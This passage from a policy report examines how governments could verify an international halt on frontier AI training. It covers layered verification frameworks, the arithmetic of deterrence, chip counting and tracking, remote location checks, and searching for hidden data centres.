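A cap on total inference does little to stop AI models from doing AI research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If a country's data centres could run a million copies of a capable model at once (an illustrative number), 1% of them would do the work of 10,000 researchers. A cap low enough to prevent that would shut down most ordinary services.

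A permitted site could also produce synthetic training data, meaning examples written by a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that such a site could generate the attempts for a forbidden reinforcement-learning run elsewhere. An operator could have a model attempt millions of mathematics problems, discard the wrong answers and store the rest until the halt ended. These solutions would look the same as ones written for a student.

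A rule on models helps with part of this, because inspectors who check the model's identity could notice an unfinished model generating attempts for its own training. They would not notice an approved model writing examples for another model to copy unless they also checked the training data at the site where the other model is trained. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the origin of training data among the things inspectors can verify now or soon, but they can only check it at sites they know about.

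A model can get better results from more computation without further training. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer. After 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The weights have not changed, so a rule on models would not cover the improvement. Testers could allow for it by giving the model many attempts before approving it, but they cannot anticipate all the software that people will build around it. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group combined a commercial model with its own software to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

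Here a cap on total inference is more useful, and it is less intrusive because the verifier does not need to see any queries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says inspectors can verify the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, now or in the near future. A national cap would still let a government use its whole allowance on one problem. To prevent that, inspectors would need a limit for each task and a way to recognise which queries belong to the same task.

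### A workable compromise?

The strongest argument for inference-only operation is that inspectors would need to check whether anyone is creating a new AI. According to the notes to the draft treaty, this is much easier than checking that an existing AI is doing nothing dangerous. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Even some people who want much stricter controls would allow inference. One commenter on *AI 2040*, who would ban all new models and prefers as little computing power in the world as possible, would let companies keep offering models already in wide use because those probably won't cause a loss of control.

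That argument works better for old models than for the chips. If the agreement fails, every chip that runs a chatbot could go back to training. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the people who wrote the plan gave their own agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the stock of chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, a rate made up for illustration, both countries would end the halt with 32 times the computing power they had at the start and could then race faster than before.

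A growing chip industry would also help secret projects by giving them more chips to steal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that checks at monitored data centres reveal nothing about unmonitored ones, where an AI race could continue in secret.

These are better arguments against making more chips than against using the existing ones. Governments could allow only enough production to replace worn-out chips, which would keep services running without adding to the stock. One contributor to *AI 2040* favours heavy limits on the supply of computing power and guesses that in many scenarios these limits would gain 15 to 30 years on their own. The draft treaty, by contrast, presumes approval for chip sales between members. It is stricter about chip-making equipment, since a country could join, build factories and then leave.

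The remaining risk comes from the models themselves and grows the longer governments wait. A halt that began with the models of August 2025 could have left almost all of them running with few extra rules. One that began in December 2026 would probably have to keep the models best at AI research out of use, including inside the companies that made them. Inspectors would then have to check which model each site was running, as well as whether the site was training one. If the equipment for remote checks is not ready, the notes to the draft treaty suggest stationing inspectors permanently at the site or keeping the chips switched off until it is.

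## How do the proposed layered frameworks work?

No single check can cover everything a halt requires. Counting new chips at a factory doesn't show what older chips are computing, and a monitor inside a declared data centre can't show what is happening in an undeclared one. Any check may also miss a violation by chance, or because the party being checked has found a way to fool it. Researchers have therefore designed frameworks that combine several verification layers, which are sources of evidence that can each work even if the others fail.

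### How imperfect checks add up

Suppose a framework has *n* independent layers and each has probability *p* of catching a certain violation. The violation escapes one layer with probability 1 − *p* and escapes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one layer catches it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Six independent layers that each catch a violation 30% of the time would together catch it 88% of the time, because 0.7⁶ is about 0.12. The 30% is invented, since engineers have not yet built or tested several of the layers.

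This result depends heavily on the layers failing independently. If there is a 20% chance that all six fail at once, perhaps because the violation happens at a site that none of them covers, the chance of detection falls to 0.8 × 88%, or about 71%. Adding two more layers would raise it only to 75%, and no number of layers could raise it above 80%. Halving the shared weakness to 10% would raise the chance of detection to 79% with the original six layers. A designer may therefore gain more by fixing a weakness that the layers share than by adding another layer.

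False alarms add up as well. If each of the six layers wrongly reports a violation in one year out of ten, at least one of them will do so in 47% of years. Waiting for two layers to report a violation before accusing anyone would cut false accusations to 11% of years, but would also cut the chance of catching a real violation from 88% to 58%.

A record may fail a check because of an attempt to cheat, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for a monitoring system, explains that a prover who can blame every anomaly on a malfunction has less to fear from detection, while a verifier who treats every fault as a breach will soon wreck the agreement. It proposes testing beforehand to find the common faults and agreeing on a procedure that ends in a clear finding of error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier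 could first ask for clarification, then investigate, then insist on a more intrusive check at one site. If doubts remained, it could impose a partial penalty or demand that a cluster pause.

### When cheating stops paying

A verifier does not have to make cheating impossible. The same draft borrows a model from cryptography, the "covert adversary", which describes an opponent who wants to cheat but also wants to stay hidden. Such an opponent will keep to the rules if

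probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

Suppose a government values a secret training run at 10 and the harm from exposure at 12. To deter it, the probability of detection must exceed 10/12, or 83%. Six independent layers with the figures above would be enough, because together they have an 88% chance of detecting the run. The shared weakness lowers that chance to 71%, which is too low.

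The need for secrecy gives the verifier an advantage, because a covert attacker loses the first time an attempt is discovered, while one who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying. This makes random sampling effective. If a secret project consists of 300 separate jobs, a verifier who examines a random 1% of all the jobs at a site has a 95% chance of examining at least one of the 300.

That advantage shrinks if a cheat has a trick that works every time. A government could develop one by practising in secret on a replica of the monitoring system, and examining more jobs would then add little. The government would still have to defeat every layer at once. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some of the checks, so that outside experts can look for flaws, and keeping others confidential, so that a cheat can't rehearse against them. Stored evidence has a similar effect if inspectors can re-examine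 it later with better software, because a cheat can't practise against tests that haven't been written yet.

The consequences of being caught depend on how the other government would respond. Baker and colleagues list several possible responses, including abandoning the limits, imposing sanctions or export controls, withdrawing security guarantees, and launching cyber or military attacks. All of these would also hurt the country that carried them out, so a violator might doubt the threat, and even good detection does little to deter a government that expects no response.

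Verification can also reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the AI race. It concludes that verification would probably make an agreement more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead.

The size of the possible lead depends on time. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that pause their AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later it would need less than six, because it would have much more compute. The leader would then have less time to respond, so it would need more monitoring to deter the attempt. In the paper's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement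 is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start.

The exact months depend on assumed payoffs and are a poor guide to a real treaty, but it is plausible that a fixed set of checks deters less as chips accumulate. That is another reason to limit chip production during a halt to replacing worn-out chips. Cheap monitoring is also important. The target in the draft on mutually trusted chips is equipment that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

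### From company claims to rival states

Combining different kinds of evidence is an older idea than the proposals for a halt. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) collected institutional, software and hardware mechanisms that would let AI developers prove claims about their own conduct. The UN Scientific Advisory Board still sorts its options in much the same way, with whistleblower protection as a separate category.

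*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could check each other's large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the run. Inspectors would recompute parts of the run to check whether the recorded training produced those weights. They would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster unnoticed. All of these elements reappear in later frameworks.

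*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, and sorts them by how much cooperation they need. Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence need little or no cooperation. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the suspected country's permission. Tracking the location of chips, and having chips report on their own use, need rules about hardware. Sorting the methods this way is useful for planning a halt because it shows which ones would remain available if a country expelled its inspectors.

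However, a list of ten methods does not provide ten layers of verification. Customs data, for instance, might reveal that chips are missing but could never reveal what they are computing. Baker and colleagues found that earlier research left it unclear how to combine methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses without creating new ones. Their July 2025 study is the fullest attempt to work that out.

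### The six layers

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research literature and interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware, machine learning and international relations. They started from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses and adapted it to AI. They identified more than 20 verification methods and, for each one, looked for ways a prover might get around it and for countermeasures. They set 15 of the methods aside as supplements because these were too narrow or too easy to evade. The others form six layers.

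Each of the six layers must handle every part of verification, from checking declared work to ruling out hidden clusters. One complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, and the other five would be backups.

A halt is one of many possible rules the study covers. A developer that broke a halt would have a new model that outperformed its predecessors and had a suspect training history, and the layers are meant to expose either sign. But they are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Two thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A run could therefore be clearly illegal under the draft and still be too small for this framework to detect reliably. The framework suits a halt with a limit near today's frontier better.

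**Security features in chips.** Some AI chips already have secure boot, which prevents them from starting unless they are running approved system software. That software could record each job and sign the record with a secret key inside the chip, producing a certificate of which code and data went into a model. A chip could also slow itself down unless it received regular confirmation that its owner was complying. This layer gives the clearest view of the computation because the evidence comes from the chips that perform it.

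It also has the worst security problems. The prover controls the building, and the verifier may distrust the companies that designed and made the chips. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

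**Network taps** would copy a sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. If the traffic did not fit the declared work, the verifier would have evidence of a false declaration or an undeclared job. Technicians could add taps to chips already in use, and could choose the taps' parts for security instead of speed. Capturing all the traffic would require redesigning proprietary networking hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the AI chip. Taps farther from the chip capture less traffic, and the verifier can't use encrypted traffic without the key. Researchers also lack a complete method for proving from traffic that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else.

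Analogue sensors would measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. They cannot show which model is running, so the verifier would combine them with recomputation, rerunning random pieces of the declared work on hardware it trusts. It would then use the sensor readings to judge whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Hidden training might make declared jobs look unusually slow, or make the chips use more power than those jobs need.

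A prover might be able to fake a convincing record of work it never did, so recomputation needs extra tests to catch forgeries. The sensors are also imprecise. If their error were 5% (an invented figure), a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000 of them. At 50% of their top FP8 speed, those 5,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days.

**People.** The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They work because large AI projects involve many people. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and probably omit many others, such as the staff who build and maintain data centres. Whistleblowers report violations, and interviews may expose them by accident when two accounts conflict. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages or break into computers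 without the prover's consent.

Governments already know how to do these things and could begin soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. A careful government would tell only a small group of people about a violation, choose them for loyalty and keep them under surveillance. Another weakness is that, in an agreement with many members, countries without strong intelligence agencies would have to rely on American or Chinese findings.

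The supplementary methods, such as financial audits and satellite images, can make these layers more effective. For example, satellites would struggle to find a data centre that a government had built under water. But few companies have experience of building one, so the government would have to bring in outsiders, who might reveal it.

### How independent are the layers?

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent". The layers' sensors and software are, because they use different physical evidence, but the layers are less independent in what they fail to detect.

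Hidden data centres are the most serious example of a weakness that several layers share. Taps and sensors work only where someone has installed them, so both depend on inspectors who track chips from the factory. Chips that lock themselves also depend on a search, because someone first has to find the factories and the older chips without locks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, concludes that the search for hidden facilities determines whether verification succeeds. If that search fails, inspectors monitor only the chips that countries choose to show them.

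The three layers that rely on people also weaken together as AI takes over the work of engineers, because fewer people need to know about a secret project. Baker and colleagues expect some human involvement to persist, since people will probably still run the organisations and build the data centres. They also suggest training the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Removing that training would itself require people, who could become informants.

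Some connections between layers help the verifier. To sabotage a chip's security features, a government might have to alter the chip's design. One interviewee with chip manufacturing experience said that many employees would normally know about such a change, which needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. The layers that rely on people therefore provide their own evidence and also make the technical layers harder to defeat.

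Designers can remove some of the shared weaknesses. The draft on mutually trusted chips proposes building each monitoring point from several very simple devices with separate supply chains and comparing their outputs, so an attacker would have to compromise all of the devices in the same way. This does not address hidden sites, which the draft treats as a separate problem that has to be solved first.

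A lower limit on training would also leave fewer usable layers. Baker and colleagues think that only chip features and network taps might be reliable for detecting small-scale use of frontier models, because sensors have too wide a margin of error and too few people need to be involved for checks that rely on personnel. If the same is true of small training runs, MIRI's limits would have to rely mainly on two layers instead of six. If each layer independently caught 30% of violations, the two together would catch 51%. Both also face some of the hardest engineering problems.

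### Safeguards against the verifier

Equipment used to detect cheating could also reveal trade secrets or let a foreign government switch off another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore propose limiting what each layer can do, as well as leaving ordinary computers alone. Computers that analyse the evidence would release very little information, perhaps only whether a site had passed.

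Both countries would use the same simple, published designs for taps and sensors. The prover could keep the devices off the internet, scan them before installation, and take apart a random sample. Interviewers would have to stay within a narrow list of agreed subjects. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they do not recommend developing any, because governments could easily abuse them.

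Locks on chips need particular care because they can be used to punish as well as monitor. An agreement could require several parties to approve any order to disable chips. Alternatively, the prover could issue its own licences while the verifier watched. The verifier would then know about every licensed chip but could not turn any off.

Safeguards like these also limit what the verifier can learn. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each new check may expose something of strategic value, but restricting what it exposes leaves some doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more checks, which raise the same problem again. Better AI analysis does not resolve this, because it helps inspectors infer secrets as well as detect violations.

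This is a good objection to the simple formula for layers, which treats every extra layer as a benefit. It applies most strongly to new devices inside data centres and less strongly to foreign intelligence gathering. Intelligence agencies are already trying to learn what happens in data centres, so counting their work as a layer exposes little new information.

### Which agreements could governments verify?

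*Verification for International AI Governance*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, starts from possible agreements and examines what each would require. Its 27 authors wanted conclusions that would survive changes in technology and politics, so they made four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to regulate even this secret work.

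The table gives their judgements on examples from five families of agreement. Rules on computing in data centres are the closest to a halt.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
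| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that are easiest to verify resemble existing ones. Countries that pool resources in a joint institution can usually see how it uses them, as the members of the European Coal and Steel Community could. Agreements to share chips are harder because the recipient might misuse the chips later, and the giver has to be willing to accept that risk. Agreements on weapons are hardest because weapons move around and armies want to keep how they work secret.

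The Oxford estimate of a few years for data centres depends on new monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre where the evidence can be examined. Those years start when a serious effort begins, so the 17 months since publication have not necessarily brought the date closer.

The Oxford researchers are most optimistic about equipment outside the chips. They think focused work might produce and install it in as little as several months, though they acknowledge many open questions about cost and difficulty. Adding new security features to chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. The researchers think the security features already in some leading chips might offer a shortcut. Governments could use those features alongside network monitoring, so that if one had a flaw, the other would still work.

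The framework's pessimistic assumptions make it more relevant to a halt, because a system that could cope with training across small sites and with better algorithms might still work as the compute limit came down. The inspection system would have to be much larger, though, because there are far more small data centres than large ones. The researchers also say that governments could exempt less powerful hardware to make an agreement easier to carry out, but much AI work would then fall outside the rules.

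### Where the frameworks agree and differ

The newest framework, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), has authors from the United States, China and Europe. Published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, it draws on past cooperation between the United States and China and discusses how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These seem to correspond roughly to checks by people and institutions, technical evidence that the prover supplies, and monitoring through chips and data centres.

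It covers shared safety commitments in general, and a halt would be among the most demanding of these. The joint authorship matters because each government would have reason to suspect a system that only the other side had designed. Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust.

| | Wasil and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | *Verification for International AI Governance* | Shih and colleagues |
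|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule checked** | No unauthorised training or data centres | Rules on models, data and code in projects using thousands of chips for months | Five families of agreement, including rules for data centres | Safety commitments restated as checkable claims |
| **Access required** | Little or none for five methods; inspections or hardware rules for five | None for intelligence; staff, sites and chips for the other layers | Monitored hardware in data centres and a joint site for analysis | Varies with the approach |
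| **Main evidence** | Remote sensing, trade and energy data, inspections, chip reports | Chip certificates, network traffic, sensor readings, testimony and intelligence | Cryptographic commitments to what the chips did | Oversight, proofs and infrastructure |
| **Trust assumed** | Varies; inspectors need the host's cooperation | Both sides trust devices they have vetted | Both sides trust hardware they have inspected and still monitor | Both sides trust methods they helped to develop |
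| **Readiness** | National methods first; chip reports need new hardware | People soon; technical layers need more research | A few years of serious effort for data centres | Varies; more research and testing needed |

The frameworks agree that governments should not rely on one method and that the technical checks need more work. Both large 2025 reports also build their systems around chips. This agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from separate teams, but Miles Brundage led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims and is an author of both reports, so the same people could have overlooked the same problem more than once.

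The reports disagree about the security features in existing chips. The Oxford researchers base one of their two technical approaches on these features, though they call for more research into how well they would withstand very sophisticated attacks. Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break the current versions. If so, a government that relied on them might feel safer than it was.

They also disagree about how much to rely on human evidence. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three full layers, although they are unsure how reliable any of them would be. The Oxford researchers consider personnel-based checks too unreliable and too great a security risk to support an agreement alone. They value intelligence for finding undeclared sites, but doubt that it could reliably show what all of a rival's chips were computing.

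This second disagreement matters most for a halt that starts soon, because the United States and China would have to depend largely on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies until monitoring hardware was ready. That arrangement would be acceptable on the view in the AI Frontiers article that favours human inspectors, but on the Oxford view both governments would be taking a considerable risk.

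## How would hidden chips and data centres be found?

All of these frameworks depend on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors can count chips as they leave the factory and follow each one to a declared site, or they can search a country for buildings whose appearance or electricity use resembles a data centre's. Most proposals rely mainly on counting, because almost any large building could house the chips.

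### Counting chips from the factory

Counting chips starts with production, which depends on a few companies. TSMC makes most advanced AI processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments could track every new AI chip, and could halt production if tracking failed.

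Inspectors can also check the number of chips a packaging plant reports against the amount of memory delivered to it. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory, the plant reports one million finished chips, and memory makers delivered 6.6 million stacks (all invented numbers). The reported chips would account for six million stacks, and someone would have to explain the other 600,000, which would be enough for 100,000 more chips. Spoiled parts would account for some of the extra stacks.

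Sales and shipping records show where the chips went. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite the Blue Lantern programme, under which the US State Department checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those components could reveal an undeclared site.

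Each chip also needs an entry in a register with its serial number, owner and location, which the owner updates whenever the chip moves, fails or is scrapped. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this possible almost immediately if countries grant access. Inspectors don't need to read every serial number, because if 2% of a site's entries are false, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

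*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspectors compare each building with its declared design, examine the areas that supposedly contain no chips, and check whatever leaves the site during a visit.

The last step is to reconcile the totals:

unexplained chips = made or imported − exported − destroyed − declared

For example, a country might have made or imported 1,200,000 chips, exported 80,000 and destroyed 100,000 in front of inspectors. It should have 1,020,000 left. If it declares 970,000, 50,000 are unexplained. But a 5% error in the 1,200,000 figure would be 60,000 chips, which is more than the gap, so the gap is weak evidence of hidden chips unless the production records are very accurate.

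Outsiders' estimates of chip numbers are not that accurate. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments from its revenue, reported product mix and estimated prices. For one older model, the A100, Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives about 148,000 units for part of early 2022, with a 90% range of 113,000 to 191,000. In April 2026 Epoch AI also corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips, which had inflated its world total by about a million H100 equivalents, or 5%. Inspectors with factory records should do much better, because they would not have to infer the number of chips from revenue.

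### Chips the records miss

New chips are easier to find than existing ones. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July, uses a later Epoch AI total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total.

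Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers could probably trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates, according to *Introducing Plan A*, that the American and Chinese governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips if they worked together and used the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

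Smuggled chips are harder to trace because the manufacturer's records end with the first buyer. Epoch AI added estimates of Nvidia chips smuggled into China to its data only in April 2026. Whoever holds these chips has broken American export rules and has good reason to hide them, so an agreement might need an amnesty for owners who declare them by a deadline.

China's own production is a different problem, because a Chinese factory can sell to a Chinese buyer without leaving any foreign sales or customs record. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and that significant Chinese output will come in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforces its sanctions strictly. If so, domestic chips would matter more in a long halt than at the start of one. A secret factory is unlikely in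 the next few years, since plants that make frontier chips are too large and complex to hide. Under-reporting the output of a known factory is a more likely way to cheat, so foreign inspectors would need to be inside it.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

A chip can help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, and no signal travels faster, so the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance:

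distance ≤ 300 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2

Suppose a customer says a chip is in Singapore. If a server there gets a reply from the chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, could not reply in less than 17 milliseconds. These limits assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, and network equipment adds further delay, so the chip is usually well inside the distance limit. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area where the chip could be.

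This check proves only that something holding the chip's key is within that distance. According to MIRI, a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from current chips and fake a location. The check also doesn't show what the chip is computing, and it works only on chips that have the feature or that technicians have fitted with a secondary processor.

Locating chips by timing their replies is better suited to catching smugglers than to verifying a halt. A smuggled chip is in the wrong country, but a chip hidden to evade a halt may be only 50 km from its declared site, which adds just a third of a millisecond to the round trip. To detect such a small difference, the verifier would need its own server at the declared site. A reply within a tenth of a millisecond would show that the chip was within 15 km of that server. A missing reply is also useful evidence, because inspectors can visit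 the site and ask to see the chip. This method would not find chips that were never registered.

The US Congress is considering location checks to stop chip smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would let companies track chips through inspections, formal statements by the company or remote signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could track chips.

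They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that the magazine had asked Nvidia in October about possible uses of its Fleet Intelligence software. By mid-November, Nvidia had still not publicly confirmed that it had the technology the bill requires.

Congress is also close to restricting chip sales to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The main bill would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. This would slow the growth of China's stock but make smuggling more profitable, and smuggled chips are among the hardest to count later.

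### Searching for data centres from outside

The largest data centres are hard to miss. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated that the computers at the largest operating site, Colossus 2, could draw 946 megawatts (MW). Meta has spent about $18 billion on construction at its Prometheus site in Ohio, according to Epoch AI figures cited by TechSpot. Epoch AI finds these sites through news reports, building permits and satellite images, then estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside.

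Those estimates are rough, even though they cover sites in the United States that mostly aren't being hidden. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the true cooling capacity may be twice or half the modelled figure. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute.

Small sites are harder to find because they look like other buildings. The descriptions in this table come from *How to Catch a GPU*.

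| H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Far more cooling than a building of about 2,000 square metres normally has |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | The same equipment as on a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

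The evidence that satellite images can reveal data centres above 10 MW comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above that size in its test and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than knowing which part of a country to photograph. But intelligence agencies may have better methods than those researchers have published. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are especially promising because heat is difficult to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents if a government is actively concealing it.

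A government could also divide its chips among several smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, which is below the size that Clymer's classifier could detect, and says a state could probably hide a cluster that small. Ten such clusters would hold 50,000 chips.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller clusters to someone who can trust the meters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. A cluster with its own meter would stand out, because most businesses use far less power at night. Even without that meter, a utility can compare the power entering a section of the grid with the total on its customers' meters, and any large difference suggests a hidden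 load. BC Hydro in Canada used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing power, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 of these growing sites at the peak, each using roughly as much power as a 16-chip cluster.

A cluster behind the meter of a large business is harder to find. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask 16 chips, so inspectors would have to visit some at random. The chance of finding at least one of a project's clusters follows the formula for independent layers, so it rises with the number of clusters.

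Inspections are much more likely to catch large training runs than small ones, because large runs need more clusters. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP within two years, the project would need about 131 clusters, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one if they visited 2.3% of the hosts, or about 2,650 a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, one or two clusters would be enough, and inspectors would have to visit between 78% and 95% of all the hosts.

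Parshall points out that the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so the middle figure is realistic for a government policing its own companies. It is much less realistic for foreign inspectors, since the New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia only 18 inspections each per year.

The larger problem is that Parshall assumes honest meters and power from the public grid. In a halt between the United States and China, the government that controls the meters may itself be cheating, and it could also generate its own power. Foreign inspectors could ask to install their own meters, but the American grid alone has about 200,000 local feeder lines, and neither government would readily give a rival a detailed view of its power supply. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, without cooperation a state can learn only the "broad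 shape" of another's investment in compute and power.

Finding a small cluster may not prove a violation either, because MIRI's draft allows a group of chips below the cap on its own. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* notes that the owner of such a cluster could deny doing anything prohibited. Inspectors would have to show that the cluster was working with others.

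### How many uncounted chips are too many?

A state with one million H100 equivalents that hid 5% of them would have 50,000 chips for secret work. One million is close to the number that Epoch AI attributes to China without naming an owner. Running at 50% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the hidden chips would together perform 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 hours and reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run of late 2025, in roughly 230 days.

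The table repeats the calculation for other hidden shares. All the times would be half as long in FP8, the faster number format.

| Share hidden | Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150,000 | 3.7 hours | 77 days |
| 5% | 50,000 | 11 hours | 231 days |
| 1.5% | 15,000 | 37 hours | 2.1 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years |
| 0.01% | 100 | 231 days | 317 years |

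Suppose the verifier wants any secret run to take at least a year, so that other methods have time to expose it. With a training limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 3.2% of chips could stay hidden. If the AI Futures Project is right that governments could find 98.5% of chips, a good count would be enough. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 0.006% could stay hidden, or 63 chips out of a million, and no proposed counting method is close to that accurate. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two other proposals that would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would allow 6.3% to stay hidden. A cap of 16 unmonitored chips is stricter than all of these, since a single hidden cluster of 17 would break it.

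The low limit is still useful because it includes a margin of safety. A secret run that just exceeded it would be a violation but probably not a catastrophe, so a verifier could accept missing some small violations and concentrate on ruling out large ones. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the 3.2% that was tolerable at the start shrinks to about 0.12% after three years.

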